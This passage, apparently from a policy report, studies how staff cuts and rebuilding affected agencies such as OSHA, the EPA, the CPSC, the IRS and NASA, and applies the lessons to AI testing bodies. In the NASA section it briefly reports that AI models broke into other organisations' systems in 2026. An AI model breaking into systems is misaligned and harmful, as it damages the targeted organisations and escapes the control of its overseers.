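The Kansas City move was a single event, and it coincided with other changes, including the start of a pandemic. Brazilian elections provide a cleaner test of turnover. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares towns where a new party narrowly won the mayor's office with towns where it narrowly lost. The outcome of such a close race is close to chance, so the two groups of towns should be alike in most other respects.

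Newly elected parties replaced managers and ordinary employees in many services. In schools run by the town, pupils' test scores were then 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. There was no effect in local schools that the town did not run. *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023) reproduced the main results with only minor differences.

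The loss is small for any one pupil, but it appeared even though the towns had not cut their workforces. *Political Turnover and Bureaucratic Disruption*, a companion paper by the same researchers, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, found that town payrolls grew after a change of party and that the share of new employees was 11 percentage points higher. Headcount alone would not have shown that the schools had got slightly worse. A new mayor may also change how schools are run, so staff turnover may not explain the whole drop.

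Elections disturb the US federal workforce much less. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the personnel records of about 3.5 million civilian employees outside the defence department from 1988 to 2011. It excludes political appointees, who nearly all leave when the president does. Among the roughly 7,000 career officials in the Senior Executive Service, the top rank of the civil service, the annual departure rate rose from 7.7 per cent to 9.3 per cent in a new president's first year, or about 110 extra departures. Among all employees the rate barely changed, and in the grades just below the top it fell slightly, perhaps because people stayed to compete for the vacancies.

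Their model explains why the effect is greatest among senior officials. An official gains from pay and loses from working on policies they dislike, and the loss grows with the square of the distance between the agency's policy and the official's own view. Influence reduces this distance, so an official who can pull policy halfway towards their own view suffers only a quarter of the loss. If new appointees stop inviting that official to meetings and the influence disappears, the loss quadruples, even if the appointees' aims are no further from the official's than their predecessors' were. Junior employees never had this influence, so they don't face the same increase.

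Departures were highest where a president's politics clashed with the agency's mission. About 20 per cent of senior officials would normally leave over three years if the president cared about the agency and broadly agreed with it. The figure was about 26 per cent if the president disagreed with the agency and rarely mentioned it, and the three years included a change of president. The invented institute lost that share in one year, so a normal change of president is a far milder shock than a serious cut.

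Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, found virtually no political cycle in the civil service in records from 1997 to 2019. The two results are compatible if the effect is confined to a few thousand senior people. The American AI testing centre similarly lost its directors while its headcount hardly changed. Neither study covers the attempted mass dismissals of 2025, and stability under earlier presidents is weak evidence of what such a policy does.

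### Whether fewer supervisors mean more harm

Lower output at an agency matters to the public only if the output was doing some good. The clearest evidence that an agency's output can do good comes from another office move. In 1983 the regional body that supervised savings and loan associations, lenders that mostly made home loans, moved from Little Rock to Dallas for better transport links, a reason unrelated to the state of the lenders. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Two field supervisors remained to watch almost 500 lenders in five states. A few years later, each supervisor normally had three lenders at most.

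Kandrac and Schlusche (2018), in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, compared federally chartered lenders in this region with similar ones elsewhere. Both groups had the same rules, so the comparison isolates the effect of having people to enforce them. The lenders that had lost their supervisors raised the share of their assets in risky property investments by about 7 percentage points. They also grew faster and used more accounting tricks to look sound. More of them failed, and each failure cost the public insurance fund more, partly because nobody closed insolvent lenders promptly. The local economy is an unlikely cause, because commercial banks in the same region had a different supervisor and showed no such pattern.

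Rebuilding took about two years. Late in 1983 the White House budget office ordered staff reductions, which discouraged hiring just when the supervisory office most needed it. An earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche's *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2017), reports that the extra risk-taking stopped once the authorities brought in examiners and supervisors from other parts of the country. But loans made in the meantime stayed on the books and continued to go bad.

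There are more studies of workplace safety, but their findings agree less. Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety agency picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that had not had a random inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), Levine told Congress that injuries fell by 9.4 per cent and their cost by 26 per cent after an inspection. The researchers found no sign that inspections closed firms or led to job losses, but their sales estimate was too imprecise to rule out a fall of 8 per cent.

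The study's design was slightly weaker than its title suggests. The Department of Labor rated the evidence as moderate because the researchers did not know which firms had been in the draw and had to choose comparison firms by matching on industry, region and size.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (2023), the same three researchers, Johnson, Levine and Toffel, studied a federal programme in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) also chose workplaces by lottery. They estimated that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a fall of 9 per cent. The result they had committed in advance to reporting was smaller. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, from Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports a 3 per cent fall in injuries at workplaces that OSHA selected.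 If inspections had no effect, there would be a 7 per cent probability of a result at least that large by chance.

Part of the gap arises because OSHA inspected only about 80 per cent of the workplaces it had selected and also inspected 24 per cent of those it had not. A crude correction for this raises the 3 per cent to about 5. The rest of the gap probably reflects choices about method and the number of years counted.

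Other research is also inconsistent. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, compared workplaces just above and just below the injury rate that put them on OSHA's priority list, and estimated that an inspection cut injuries by about 20 per cent. But they noted that most earlier studies had found little or no effect. Inspections probably reduce injuries, but the size of the reduction is still quite uncertain.

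OSHA had 846 inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, a fall of 13 per cent, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). Suppose each of the missing 110 would have made 40 visits a year to workplaces like those in the lottery. At 2.4 injuries prevented per visit, a single year without them would lead to about 10,600 additional serious injuries over the next five years. Arnold Ventures' more cautious figure of 0.8 per visit gives about 3,500. Both estimates are rough, since many inspections follow complaints or accidents and may prevent more or fewer injuries than random ones.

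### The same staff, better directed

The strongest case for tolerating smaller agencies comes from the same researchers. OSHA tended to send inspectors to workplaces with bad records, but a workplace that was dangerous three years ago may have improved, and some dangerous workplaces do not improve after a visit. In *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2024) used software to predict where a visit would prevent the most injuries. They estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same budget. Sending inspectors where the software predicted the most injuries would have worked almost as well.

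On these figures, OSHA could lose 13 per cent of its inspectors and still prevent as many injuries if each inspection became 15 per cent more effective, which is well within the estimated gain. A cut could also push managers to choose inspections more carefully. But an agency that improved its targeting and kept its inspectors would prevent more injuries, so the finding is a better argument for using staff well than for cutting them. The gain is also calculated from past data. In practice, employers who work out that the software will never select them may become careless, so an agency should keep some inspections random.

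### What applies to AI testing

The staffing arithmetic applies to any organization that hires and loses people. The lesson from NIFA's budget office probably applies too, since a small testing institute may have only two or three people who can run its tests for biological weapons. The value of long service is less certain, because knowledge of AI models goes out of date quickly.

If a tester learns at a steady rate and half of what they know becomes useless each year, a veteran of six years knows only about a third more than a colleague of two years. If only a tenth became useless each year, as might be true of farm economics, the veteran would know about two and a half times as much. An AI testing body can therefore replace lost technical knowledge sooner than most agencies, provided it can hire. Any interruption also does it more harm. On the same assumption, a team that has no access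 to new models for a year loses half its useful knowledge even if nobody resigns. At the pace Lionel Tarassenko described to the Lords, a gap in supervision as long as the one that followed the move to Dallas would span about six generations of models.

Some knowledge stays useful for longer. Staff who have dealt with a company for years know which engineer will answer frankly, why an earlier test gave a misleading result, and how to word a demand so that a court will uphold it. This knowledge matters more to a regulator such as the European AI Office than to a team that only runs tests.

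AI tools can replace part of the labour. If software can do 60 per cent of a testing team's work ten times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, the team can do a little over twice as much. It could lose half its people and still keep up, unless the number of models to test had also doubled. The remaining 40 per cent would include deciding what to test, persuading a company to share a model and judging whether a strange result is real. Those tasks depend most on experienced people, so a body that cuts senior staff because software now runs the tests may lose the people it still needs most.

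Targeting inspections better helps less in AI than in workplace safety. OSHA and its state partners inspect under 1 per cent of the millions of workplaces they oversee, so it matters a great deal which ones they choose. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a testing body can look at all of them, though it can still benefit from choosing more carefully which dangers to test for.

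The savings and loan case is probably the closest parallel, because Congress had recently allowed those lenders into businesses they did not know well, and AI companies are also moving quickly into new areas. But the supervisors who left Little Rock could demand corrections, and safety inspectors can issue fines. The testing institutes in Britain and the United States can do neither, so losing their staff may change companies' behaviour less.

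Harm is also harder to count. Researchers needed thousands of injuries to detect a change of a few per cent, and they still disagreed about its size. Serious AI incidents are still rare, so a government that halved its testing staff could go several years without statistical evidence of whether that was a mistake.

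## Regulators that were cut and rebuilt: the EPA, the CPSC and the IRS

Three American regulators, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), have each lost at least a sixth of their staff and later regained some or all of it. The EPA passed its pre-cut size within four years of its lowest point. The CPSC shrank for 27 years and then regained less than a third of the staff it had lost. The IRS had regained most of its lost staff by 2024, but about a quarter of its employees left in the first half of 2025.

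### The EPA's cuts of 1981 to 1983

The EPA's table of its budget and workforce goes back to 1970. Through 2016 it shows how many full-time equivalents (FTE) the agency employed, but from 2017 it shows only the FTE ceiling the agency set for itself, so the last three rows below are not strictly comparable with the rest.

| Fiscal year | FTE |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 13,078 |
| 1981 | 12,667 |
| 1982 | 11,402 |
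| 1983 | 10,832 |
| 1984 | 11,420 |
| 1985 | 12,410 |
| 1987 | 13,442 |
| 1990 | 16,318 |
| 1999 | 18,110 |
| 2012 | 17,106 |
| 2015 | 14,725 |
| 2024 | 15,130 (ceiling) |
| 2025 | 14,130 (ceiling) |
| 2026 | 12,312 (ceiling) |

Anne Gorsuch, a Colorado lawyer whom many environmentalists regard as the worst administrator in the EPA's history, took over the agency in May 1981. According to *EPA History (1970-1985)*, the agency's official account (Wisman, 1985), she believed it was "grossly overstaffed". President Reagan had campaigned on shrinking central government and relieving business of regulation. Gorsuch asked for a budget of $975 million instead of $1,355 million. The White House budget office wanted a deeper cut, but she appealed to the president and prevented it.

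The evidence of waste at the EPA concerned contractors more than staff. In March 1982 the General Accounting Office (GAO) reported that changes to 444 contracts for consulting and management support had raised their cost from $126.8 million to $317.8 million. Of the 30 contracts it examined closely, ten had produced work of doubtful value and one had produced nothing. GAO also found that 92 per cent of the 444 seemed to cover at least some work that federal employees were supposed to do. Cutting staff was likely to make these problems worse. GAO's *Potential Impacts of Reducing the Environmental Protection Agency's Budget* (1982) warned that an agency with fewer people might have to contract out more work or supervise its contractors less.

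Gorsuch also planned to phase out the EPA's grants to the states, which do much of the daily enforcement of pollution law. She argued that in a successful programme nobody has to pay for the same knowledge every year. That is reasonable for a finished standard, but inspections have to be repeated because a factory's emissions can change. The EPA produced a study of how states could absorb the loss, and some EPA officials complained that it contained unrealistic options, overstated savings and arithmetical errors.

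Most of the staff reduction happened without dismissals. To meet a lower staffing ceiling in 1981, the EPA abolished 330 positions, which led to 382 personnel actions. Just over half were reassignments, downgradings or moves to part-time or temporary work, and only 100 were outright separations. After that, the agency mostly stopped replacing people who left. GAO's *Attrition of Scientists at Three Regulatory Agencies* (1982) found that layoffs also played a negligible part in the 1981 losses of scientists at the EPA, the CPSC and the Food and Drug Administration.

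A hiring freeze can also reduce staff below the level a legislature has funded. For fiscal year 1983 the administration wanted a ceiling of 8,645 permanent full-time employees at the EPA, but Congress added $10.5 million to pay for 418 more. The agency had 9,375 such employees when the year began, about 60 were leaving each month, and Gorsuch had frozen outside hiring in April 1982. If the freeze had lasted all year, the EPA would have ended it with about 8,655, close to the ceiling the administration had wanted.

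The agency's personnel director and deputy comptroller worried that relying on departures would leave gaps in key professions, because people leave more or less at random. The gaps may have been larger than random departures would cause. GAO's *Attrition of Scientists and Engineers at Seven Agencies* (1984) found that between 1979 and 1983 attrition at the EPA and the CPSC was higher among scientists and engineers than among other staff, which is consistent with the argument about outside offers.

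Wisman puts the total reduction at 4,365 employees, of whom 236 went through layoff procedures. The EPA's table shows a net fall of only 2,246 FTE between 1980 and 1983, or 17 per cent. Wisman may have counted everyone who left, including those the agency replaced.

### The Superfund scandal and the recovery

The cuts ended in a fight over toxic waste in which staff numbers were barely an issue. In December 1980 Congress created Superfund, a $1.6 billion programme to clean up abandoned waste sites and recover the cost from polluters. House committees suspected the EPA of settling with companies for too little money and demanded its enforcement files. The agency handed over thousands of documents but withheld more than 60, saying they would reveal its legal strategy. The White House claimed executive privilege, a president's right to keep some papers from Congress. St. Louis Beacon's *Contempt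 vote, views stir memories of EPA's Gorsuch, Times Beach* (2012) records that the House voted 259 to 105 on 16 December 1982 to hold Gorsuch in contempt. She was the first head of a federal agency to be cited in this way.

That same month, Times Beach, a small town in Missouri, became a concrete example in the dispute. The town had let a contractor spray its dirt roads with oil containing dioxin, a highly toxic chemical. A soil sample taken on 3 December contained dioxin at about 100 times the level officials considered hazardous. Two days later a river flooded the town, and just before Christmas the EPA confirmed the contamination. In February 1983 the agency announced it would buy out the residents.

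Gorsuch, by then Anne Burford, resigned on 9 March. Reagan's letter accepting her resignation expressed "deep regret" and did not disown the cuts (Reagan Library, 1983). The scandal sped up resistance to the cuts that had already begun in Congress. In September 1982, Congress reduced the EPA's operating budget by 4 per cent instead of the 12 per cent the administration wanted.

People disagreed at the time about how much damage the cuts had done. In a radio discussion that April, printed in Resources for the Future's *The EPA Today and Yesterday*, Harvey Alter of the US Chamber of Commerce correctly objected to comparisons with President Carter's last budget request, because outgoing presidents ask for sums they know Congress will never grant. Terry Davies of the Conservation Foundation answered that in many programmes the workload had doubled while the budget had halved. That was an exaggeration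 for the agency as a whole, whose operating budget had fallen by about 19 per cent in two years before adjusting for inflation, but research had been cut much more than the average. The economist Paul Portney pointed out that the EPA had been missing its deadlines even under Carter, because Congress kept giving it more duties than it could perform.

Reagan replaced Burford with William Ruckelshaus, who had been the EPA's first administrator from 1970 to 1973. In the EPA's *William D. Ruckelshaus*, an oral history published in 1993, he recalled asking the president only for the freedom to choose his senior staff without long political vetting by the White House. All but one or two of the agency's 13 presidential appointees had left. Within three months the Senate had confirmed 13 new ones with no votes against.

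Ruckelshaus also toured the regional offices and asked how many people had worked for the EPA from the beginning. Sometimes as many as two-thirds of the audience stood up. That can't have been typical, because the agency's 4,084 staff in 1970 equalled only 38 per cent of its 1983 workforce. Those audiences must have included an unusually high share of long-serving staff, or people who counted the agency's early years as the beginning. Still, many experienced people had evidently stayed through two bad years. Ruckelshaus said the agency had lost some very good employees, but he was surprised how many had stayed.

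This made rebuilding much easier than at the relocated agriculture agencies, where most of the experienced staff had left. The EPA's workforce passed its 1980 size in 1987, while Reagan was still president. The budget for fiscal year 1985 had already raised Superfund spending by more than half and enforcement spending by over a quarter.

### What the enforcement figures show

Staff totals don't show whether the EPA did less while it was shrinking. The political scientist B. Dan Wood tested this with monthly records of clean-air enforcement from 1977 to 1985. *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (Wood 1988) starts from the "principal-agent" view of government, in which elected politicians (the principals) direct an agency (the agent) much as an employer directs a worker. On that view, enforcement should have fallen once Reagan's appointees took charge.

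Wood used intervention analysis, which models the usual fluctuations in a monthly series and then estimates how far the series departs from that pattern after a known date. Wikisum's *Wood*, a set of unsigned graduate-school notes with a warning about their accuracy, describes the two series as monitoring of air pollution and action against violators. It lists three dates: Reagan's inauguration in January 1981 and the appointments that followed, the start of the reduced 1982 budget in October 1981, and the administrator's resignation in March 1983.

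According to the notes, enforcement jumped at the inauguration, apparently because officials wanted to finish what they could before the new leaders stopped them. It stayed high for months under appointees who opposed it, and fell only when the budget cut took effect. After the resignation, it immediately returned to its 1980 level and kept rising. Wood concluded that politicians have limited control over an agency with substantial resources and staff eager to use them, and that such an agency can even do the opposite of what politicians want.

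The staff table shows that the EPA had fewer people in fiscal year 1983 than at any time in the previous six years, so the last jump means that enforcement recovered before headcount did. Officials may have had cases ready that their superiors had been holding back, so the speed of the recovery is little evidence of whether the smaller staff could have kept it up for long. But it suggests that for at least part of the period, the agency's leaders restricted its work more than its size did.

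The study is less clear about why enforcement fell in October 1981. Congress had approved the budget, so officials lost money at the same moment they learned that both the president and Congress wanted less regulation, and the data cannot separate the two effects. In *Principal-Agent Models of Political Control of Bureaucracy* (Cook and Wood, 1989), Brian Cook challenged Wood's account of the EPA's independence and argued that a proper model must allow for several principals. The EPA could then have been obeying Congress, which was demanding stronger enforcement, when enforcement rebounded in 1983. According to the notes, the rebound went further than Congress was asking for, though that would be hard to measure.

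Wood could detect the EPA's resistance to Reagan because the data were monthly. Added up by year, the same figures make the agency look obedient, because the months of resistance and the months of decline are combined in one total. An annual staff count or budget for an AI office could easily hide a similar pattern.

### The EPA since 1999

The EPA's workforce peaked at 18,110 in 1999 and then declined gradually. Its steepest fall before 2025 came under Barack Obama, who favoured environmental regulation, during a general squeeze on federal spending. The agency lost 2,381 full-time-equivalent staff between 2012 and 2015, slightly more than in the cuts of the early 1980s, and its workforce did not recover afterwards. Unlike the earlier cuts, these were not accompanied by a contempt vote in Congress or a crisis like Times Beach, and few people outside the agency noticed them.

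President Trump's second administration set out to cut much deeper. The EPA asked Congress for $4.16 billion for fiscal year 2026, 54 per cent less than the year before, and for 12,856 full-time equivalent staff (EPA, 2025). It cited wasteful spending and the need to return work to the states, much as Gorsuch had. *Trump takes aim at EPA staffing levels, popular programs* (Reilly and Willson, 2025) reported that the administrator, Lee Zeldin, had vowed to return the core workforce to its size under Reagan, and that the agency's budget suggested artificial intelligence would make up for some of the lost staff.

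EPA staffing under Reagan ranged from 10,832 in 1983 to 14,442 in 1988, so comparisons with his presidency depend on the year chosen. The Environmental Protection Network's *Staffing Fact Sheet* (2026), from a group of former EPA employees who oppose the cuts, notes that Reagan reversed course and left the agency bigger than he found it. By its count, the 2026 plan would have removed 66 per cent of staff in science programmes and 19 per cent in enforcement, compared with the levels before Trump took office. Barry Weingast's distinction between shrinking an agency and changing what it does applies here, because an EPA without its scientists would struggle to defend new rules in court.

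Congress rejected the proposed cut to the EPA's budget but did not prevent a cut to its staff. It gave the agency $8.8 billion for 2026, only 3.5 per cent less than in 2025. The agency's workforce ceiling for 2026 is 12,312, which is 544 lower than the administration had requested in a budget less than half as large. Much of the EPA's budget goes to states and cities as grants, so Congress can maintain the total without protecting the agency's own staff.

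The EPA's headcount also fell. The Hill's *EPA down at least 733 staffers since January* (2025) reports agency figures of 17,080 staff on 1 January 2025 and 16,347 on 30 May, but the second figure still included people on paid leave who had agreed to resign. By February 2026 the Environmental Protection Network put the loss at 3,917. If the network counted from the same January figure, that is 23 per cent in about a year, more than the agency lost in the three years after 1980. Staffing had not begun to recover by the spring of 2026.

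### The CPSC's long decline

Congress created the CPSC in the early 1970s to protect people from dangerous household products, and intended it to be small. Companies must report their own unsafe products, so the CPSC did not need thousands of inspectors to find them.

The published counts use different measures. *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (Mulock 2008), a briefing for Congress, gives the counts for 1977, 1980 and 2007. GAO's *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1988) gives those for April 1981 and August 1987. *Testimony of the Honorable Nancy A. Nord* (Nord 2008), by the commission's acting chairman, gives the 2008 figures. The last figure is a plan and comes from *The Human Costs of Pander, Take 3*, a post by the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group.

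| Date | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 900 | staff |
| 1980 | 978 | staff |
| April 1981 | 814 | full-time employees |
| August 1987 | 502 | full-time employees |
| Fiscal year 2007 | 420 | full-time positions |
| Start of 2008 | under 400 | FTE at work |
| October 2008 | 444 | FTE, target |
| Fiscal year 2011 | 576 | FTE, planned |

About four-fifths of the CPSC's decline had happened by 1987. CBS News traced the decline to business leaders' complaints about the agency. The Reagan administration would have preferred to abolish the commission, and it wanted industry to write more of its own standards. But the CPSC was already losing scientists from October 1979, when Carter was president and the EPA was still growing, so Reagan deepened an existing decline.

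The cuts at the CPSC hit enforcement harder than headquarters. Between 1981 and 1987 the regional offices lost 54 per cent of their staff, while headquarters lost 31 per cent. The directorate that pursues companies lost 65 per cent of its lawyers. The CPSC depends on companies to report themselves, so it needs to credibly threaten those that don't, and it relied mostly on its lawyers to do so.

Figures on child deaths support the view that a regulator like the CPSC can shrink after it has dealt with the old hazards, provided that new ones don't arrive. Nord told Congress that since 1973 deaths of children from poisoning had fallen by 83 per cent and deaths connected with cribs by 84 per cent, and the commission had been at half its old size for most of that time. Much of the decline probably came from rules that needed little upkeep once companies had adopted them, such as those for child-resistant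 packaging and the spacing of crib bars.

The number of imported consumer products tripled between 1997 and 2006, and by then foreign factories made over 85 per cent of the toys sold in the United States. The law relied on companies to report problems themselves, which worked badly for factories in China, where American officials could neither inspect nor easily sue. When the wave of unsafe imports came in 2007, the CPSC had 90 inspectors, 15 of them at ports, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Eroding budget erodes consumer safety* (2008).

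### Toy recalls and partial regrowth

In the spring of 2007, American newspapers began reporting on poisoned pet food and toothpaste from China, neither of which was the CPSC's responsibility. Over the summer, companies recalled more than 25 million toys because of lead paint, loose magnets or beads containing a toxic chemical. For decades, consumer groups had been asking Congress to strengthen the commission, with almost no success.

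The commission was poorly equipped to respond. Only two of its three working commissioner seats were filled, and for much of 2007 it could not legally make formal decisions. Under its 2008 budget plan, it would lose another 19 posts. Commissioner Thomas Moore said that many employees were looking for other jobs because they doubted the agency would survive.

In December 2007 Congress gave the CPSC $80 million for fiscal year 2008, 28 per cent more than the year before, and the House passed a reform bill by 407 votes to none. President George W. Bush signed the final version, the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act, in August 2008. The law tightened limits on lead, required independent laboratory tests of children's products and raised the maximum fines. It also required the commission to employ at least 500 people by October 2013, if the money was available.

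Headcount grew much more slowly than the budget in the first year. Nord aimed to go from under 400 FTE to 444 by October 2008, adding more than 50 people, or roughly 13 per cent. Well over half of the extra $17.7 million went on a new testing laboratory ($8 million) and on replacing an old management computer system that its supplier was about to stop supporting ($2.3 million). An agency that has been short of money for years has to spend on replacing worn-out equipment as well as on hiring staff.

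The commission planned for 576 FTE in fiscal year 2011, which would have restored about 180 of the nearly 600 positions it had lost since 1980. Its staff has stayed at roughly 500 to 600 since then. Makers of handmade toys and sellers of second-hand goods complained that they could not afford the tests the reform required, and in 2011 Congress relaxed some of the requirements.

The CPSC came under threat again in 2025, starting with its commissioners. In May President Trump removed the three Democratic members. A federal judge ordered their return in June, but in July the Supreme Court allowed the removals to take effect while the case continued. Another member left in August, leaving only one of the five seats filled. The administration also proposed ending the CPSC's independence and moving its work into the Department of Health and Human Services to reduce overlap, a change only Congress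 can make. The overlap is limited, since the department's Food and Drug Administration handles food, drugs and cosmetics, not cribs or fireworks.

### The IRS and its $80 billion

Congress cut the IRS even though tax auditors, unlike inspectors at the EPA or the CPSC, bring in money, and cutting them can cost a government more than it saves. The agency's annual data books give the following workforce figures, in rounded full-time equivalents (FTE).

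| Fiscal year | FTE |
|---|---|
| 2010 | about 95,000 |
| 2019 | about 73,500 |
| 2022 | about 79,000 |
| 2023 | about 83,000 |
| 2024 | about 90,500 |

The decline began after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010 and Congress capped most domestic spending. Two scandals then made the IRS easy to attack. In May 2013 the Treasury's inspector general for tax found that the agency had picked out groups with names such as "Tea Party" for extra scrutiny when they applied for tax-exempt status, and a month later criticised a staff conference that had cost $4.1 million. The targeting was seriously unfair and the conference was wasteful, though it cost only about 0.03 per cent of a year's budget. Neither explains the decline, which had started two years earlier.

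In 2020 the Congressional Budget Office calculated that the IRS's funding had fallen by 20 per cent since 2010, after adjusting for inflation, and its enforcement spending by about 30 per cent. It estimated that spending another $20 billion on enforcement over ten years would bring in $61 billion.

The IRS regrew because Democrats needed revenue, not because of a disaster. In August 2022 they controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and they needed to pay for a large climate and health law, the Inflation Reduction Act. The act gave the IRS almost $80 billion on top of its usual budget, to spend by September 2031. Congress appropriated the money in advance, so the funding did not need a new vote each year.

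The IRS workforce grew by about 14 per cent in two years. The agency hired 5,000 telephone staff before the tax season of early 2023, and by its own measure the share of callers who got through rose from less than a fifth to 87 per cent. That measure leaves out many calls, so the true improvement was smaller. Auditors who can examine large partnerships take years to train, and that part of the agency grew more slowly.

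Congress began taking the money back within a year. It can pass a law cancelling money that an agency has not yet spent, which is called a rescission. In June 2023, as part of a deal to raise the limit on government borrowing, Congress cancelled $1.4 billion and the two parties agreed to cancel another $20 billion. The 2024 budget carried out that agreement by cancelling $20.2 billion. For 2025, Congress mostly extended the 2024 terms instead of writing a normal budget. Those terms included the rescission, so the IRS lost another $20.2 billion in March 2025. Together, the three cancellations removed about $42 billion, more than half of the original sum and nearly all of the money for enforcement.

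The Congressional Budget Office expected each $20 billion cancelled to reduce tax revenue by about $44 billion, more than the cancellation saved. Meanwhile, Congress held the IRS's annual budget flat, so the agency spent part of the special funding on routine work, although that money was meant to add to the annual budget.

The IRS lost staff faster than it lost funding. According to the National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, the agency had about 102,000 employees in January 2025 and under 76,000 by June, a fall of 26 per cent. These figures count people, many of them seasonal, so they are higher than the full-time-equivalent figures. In February the administration tried to dismiss thousands of probationary employees, many of them hired with the 2022 funding. However, most of the employees who left the IRS accepted an offer to resign and stay on the payroll for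 some months.

Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, argued that better software and AI would keep tax collection strong with fewer people. This is more plausible at the IRS than at most agencies, because it still runs some computer systems designed in the 1960s and matching tax returns against employers' records is easy to automate. But the IRS had a long record of finishing new computer systems late, and although the 2025 tax season went well, it was largely over before most of the departures took effect. In the summer of 2025, the agency invited some employees who had agreed to leave to change their minds.

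### How the three recoveries compare

| | EPA | CPSC | IRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff lost | 17% in 3 years | about 60% in 27 years | about 23% in 9 years |
| What started the regrowth | scandal and a poisoned town | recalls of unsafe toys | one party in full control, looking for revenue |
| Recovery from the lowest point | complete in 4 years | about 30% of the loss in 3 years, as planned | about 80% of the loss in 5 years |
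| What followed | growth until 1999, slow decline, 23% loss from 2025 | little further growth, commissioners removed in 2025 | 26% loss in 2025 |

How quickly each agency recovered had little to do with how badly it needed people. The CPSC had lost the largest share of its staff but waited longest, because for 27 years nothing happened that the public could connect with its size. Once the recalls came, it had new money within about eight months. The British government also responded quickly, promising its AI institute more money about three months after the break-ins of 2026.

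The EPA's advantage was partly luck. It lost staff quickly and visibly, under an administrator who quarrelled with Congress, at a time when the other party controlled the House and a large environmental movement was paying attention. The fight ended the cuts before most of the experienced staff had left. The agency's later, slightly larger loss between 2012 and 2015 had none of these features, and it never replaced the staff it lost. Gradual cuts may therefore be harder to reverse than sudden ones, although two episodes at one agency are weak evidence for a general rule.

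These histories fit the theory of political control better than Marver Bernstein's idea that regulators fade as they age. The EPA was 13 years old at its lowest point and then grew for 16 years. All three agencies grew again when elected politicians had a reason to want them bigger, and shrank again when that reason went away or other politicians took office.

Of the three agencies, the IRS had the most money and kept its gains for the shortest time. Its grant covered nine years, but three ordinary budget deals cancelled most of the part its opponents disliked, and one of those deals largely repeated the wording of the one before. Britain's four-year budget for the AI Security Institute is even less secure, because ministers could change it without asking Parliament to repeal a law.

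## Safety staff restored after accidents: NASA and the AI companies of 2026

NASA and AI companies are each responsible for the safety of their own technology, so the people who look for danger have the same employer as the people with a schedule to meet. NASA enlarged and reorganised its safety staff after losing a Space Shuttle and its crew of seven in 1986. After a decade of budget cuts, it lost another shuttle and seven more people in 2003. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic put more people and computing power into safety work after AI models broke into other organisations' systems. It is too early to know whether those changes will last.

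### Challenger: too few people under the wrong managers

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings sealing a joint in one of its booster rockets. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, usually called the Rogers Commission, reported that June and titled one chapter "The Silent Safety Program". The commissioners had realised after many hours of testimony that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety engineer to the teleconference the day before the launch, when NASA and the booster's manufacturer discussed whether it was too cold to fly.

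NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety overall but had only 20 staff at headquarters. One of them spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth, which together made about a third of one full-time job. At the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, attrition shrank the safety and quality staff while the number of flights grew. The commission's chapter on safety doesn't give the number of staff lost.

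NASA declared the shuttle operational in late 1982, after four test flights, and managers let the staff shrink, apparently because they believed that routine flights needed less checking. A smaller staff made some sense at the CPSC once manufacturers had adopted its rules on cribs and packaging, but the shuttle's hazards were still changing. Technicians in Florida had stopped inspecting the O-rings on site and had doubled the pressure in a leak test, which sometimes blew holes in the putty that protected the rings. The workload also grew as the staff shrank, because more flights produced more faults to track.

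The commission also blamed how safety staff were organised. Marshall's head of reliability and quality reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw hardware development. At the Kennedy Space Center, most of the safety offices reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing shuttles for flight. The Johnson Space Center in Houston had plenty of safety engineers, but they lacked expertise in Marshall's boosters.

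Of the chapter's six findings, two concern staff cuts, one concerns safety staff's dependence on the people they checked, and three concern poor reporting, missing analysis and wrong paperwork. The commission did not rank them, but its account of the O-rings suggests that having too few staff was only part of the problem. NASA found damage or a gas leak at these rings on only one of the first nine flights, but there was damage or a leak on more than half of the flights from the tenth to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last. Wiley Bunn, who ran reliability and quality at Marshall, told the commission that NASA had the data, and that the pattern "just jumps off the page" once someone arranges the data properly.

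One engineer could probably have drawn up that list in a day, but overstretched offices tend to drop work that nobody demands. The Agriculture Department's economists, for example, dropped their optional research after the move to Kansas City.

Safety staff also weakened their own position. In 1983 the safety director at Johnson proposed streamlining the system by cutting the reports that Marshall and other centres had to send to the shuttle's managers in Houston. The managers agreed, and stopped hearing about most safety problems and trends. Over the next two years Marshall sent them none of its monthly lists of open problems. Extra safety staff at Marshall would have done little good if their findings did not reach the managers.

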